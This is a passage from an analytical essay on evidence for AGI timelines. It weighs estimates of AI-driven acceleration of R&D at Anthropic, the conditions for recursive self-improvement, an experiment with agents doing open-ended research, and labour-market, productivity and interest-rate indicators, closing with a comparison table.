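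In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI R&D. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the estimates have risen since, from at least 1.5 times the old pace in that system card to 1.7 times in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card and 1.9 times in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and saw scores for unreleased models.

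METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on how it analysed the scores. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

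If AGI needs ten more years of progress at the old pace, it would arrive in 5.3 years at 1.9 times that pace, 7.1 years at 1.4 times and 9.1 years at 1.1 times.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would by itself raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It sees no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

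Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The company's prospectus says only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. A similar assessment at a second developer would help show whether the acceleration is general or Anthropic was mostly catching up.

### When the feedback would sustain itself

Even a real acceleration could be temporary. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when better AI would keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in staff or computing. Their condition is:

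> (algorithmic progress per unit of research) × (research per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues set the first at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. The third is about 6.5 if one point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) counts as one unit of capability. For the product of the three to exceed 1, the second must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each extra ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive.

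Recent progress seems to fall short of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if their estimate was right, the gain was about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

Newer answers from Anthropic's staff come closer to the threshold. The Indian Express reports that users of the company's best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive on average, double the estimate staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% per point, a doubling takes five points, or about four months at the ECI's recent rate of 15 points a year. But METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them, the polls were informal, and a faster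 employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. The amount of code is also hard to interpret. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies that researchers more than doubled their effective output, but some of his colleagues disagree.

The feedback could also stay within easily checked work, such as making training code run faster. The parts of training that AI cannot speed up would then limit the overall speedup.

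### Long projects without human rescue

AGI would have to finish long projects even when nobody has defined a good result in advance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for experiments. Those researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

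The agents did all the engineering without help, including literature searches, hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed in advance had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their judgement was much worse than their engineering. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small tests, left more than half of their model budget unspent, and mostly answered criticism by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways.

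Two rejections are a small sample, since an agent that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and stronger models have come out since. But outsiders can repeat the test with each new model, on questions whose answers aren't in its training data. If papers were regularly accepted over twenty such projects, that would be strong evidence for short timelines. If they kept being rejected while scores on checkable tasks rose, that would favour long ones.

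Companies could also publish how often people have to intervene in agents' work. At Anthropic, agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Waiting time exaggerates the need for help, because agents work quickly and people answer slowly. The number of interventions per finished project would be a better measure.

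Learning on the job is harder to measure. A new employee usually makes fewer mistakes after six months than in the first week, whereas a language model normally stays the same after its release and has to rely on notes. A test could have an AI system work in one office for six months and compare its weekly error rate with those of a new recruit and a fresh copy of the same model. No test of this kind is as well established as METR's time-horizon chart. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI can become good at general problem-solving only through slow, expensive contact with the real world. If that is right, the need to learn on the job could delay AGI even after AI can do its own research.

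### Do employers need fewer people?

If AI could replace skilled workers cheaply, employers would need fewer of them. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for early signs of this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using payroll records for millions of Americans. After late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, relative to less exposed jobs. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. In August 2026 the economists estimated that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

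AI is not the only possible cause. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and beginners are harder to train remotely, so employers that went remote may prefer experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that jobs suited to remote work did not produce the pattern on their own, which suggests remote work is at most part of the explanation. Interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

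Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no such effect in Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) combined surveys of chatbot use with official records for 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. But the average effect could be small even if employers hired fewer beginners, and the study covers chatbots that predate capable AI agents.

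Employers that use AI heavily seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing people. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, although total technical hiring grew. *Working with AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's interviews with 58 of its customers, of whom about two-thirds had hired less because of AI but only two reported job losses from automation. If employment and pay fell among experienced staff in many occupations while output kept growing, that would be much stronger evidence for short timelines. The lack of such a fall is weak evidence for long timelines, because the labour market of 2027 could look ordinary even if AGI arrived in 2031.

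### Productivity across the economy

American output per hour grew by about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, roughly twice as fast as over the following fifteen years. Computers and the internet made that possible without AGI, so a return to 3% would be weak evidence about AGI timelines. Growth of 5% or more for several years would be much harder to explain with an ordinary technology.

A survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found little sign of this. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year. In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argues that AGI is already here and yet the world has hardly changed. Many people would dispute that AGI is here, but productivity could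 well stay flat until after it arrives, so slow growth now is weak evidence of when that will be.

### What interest rates might reveal

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that early AGI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. Lenders would then demand higher rates in either case. In simplified form:

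> real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × expected growth in consumption

Here θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose θ is 1 and consumption would normally grow by 2% a year, but AI might raise growth to 10% after the first ten years. If investors were certain of this, the 30-year real rate would be about five percentage points higher. If they gave it a 20% chance, the rate would be only about 0.6 points higher, because a bond's payout is worth most to them in the futures where growth stays at 2% and they are less rich.

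A change that small would be hard to detect. The real yield on 30-year American government bonds rose from below zero at the end of 2021 to around 2.5% in 2025, and central-bank policy and heavy government borrowing are obvious explanations. Ordinary-looking rates are therefore evidence against investors being almost certain of early AGI, but many could still think it fairly likely.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

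This does not necessarily contradict Chow and colleagues, whose argument is about the level of interest rates rather than how they react to news. If investors had expected an even better model, a release could lower yields even if they still believed AGI was near. Workers who fear for their jobs might also save more, which would push rates down. The study also covers few releases, and other economic news came out in the same weeks. If real rates were several percentage points higher in many countries, with no other good explanation, that would be evidence for short timelines.

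### The indicators side by side

| Indicator | Latest reading | Would favour short timelines | Would favour long timelines | Independent of the laboratories? | Could change within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic | Over half, with outside raters | Stalls near a quarter | No | Yes |
| Pace of progress | 1.9 times the old pace at Anthropic; 1.4 with other developers included | Above 2 and rising at several developers | Returns to the old pace | Partly; METR relied on Anthropic's data | Yes |
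| Research gain per ECI point | About 9%, from staff estimates | Above 15% in a controlled trial | Stays below 10% | Partly; the model is independent but the data are not | Yes |
| Length of task done with 80% success | About three hours | A month, including untidy work | Levels off at a few days | Mostly | Yes |
| Open-ended research projects | Neither of two accepted | Regular acceptances without rescue | Rejections continue as test scores rise | Yes | Yes |
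| Learning on the job | No standard test | Errors fall as fast as a new recruit's | Experience brings little improvement | Yes, if outsiders run the test | Yes |
| Employment | Young workers in exposed jobs 19% below peers | Experienced workers lose jobs and pay in many occupations | The gap closes, or has other causes | Yes | Partly |
| Productivity growth | Nine in ten executives report no effect from AI | 5% or more for several years | Stays at 1% to 3% into the 2030s | Yes | Unlikely |
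| Long-term real interest rates | Around 2.5% in the United States in 2025 | Several points higher, with no other cause | Little change as AI improves | Yes | Yes |
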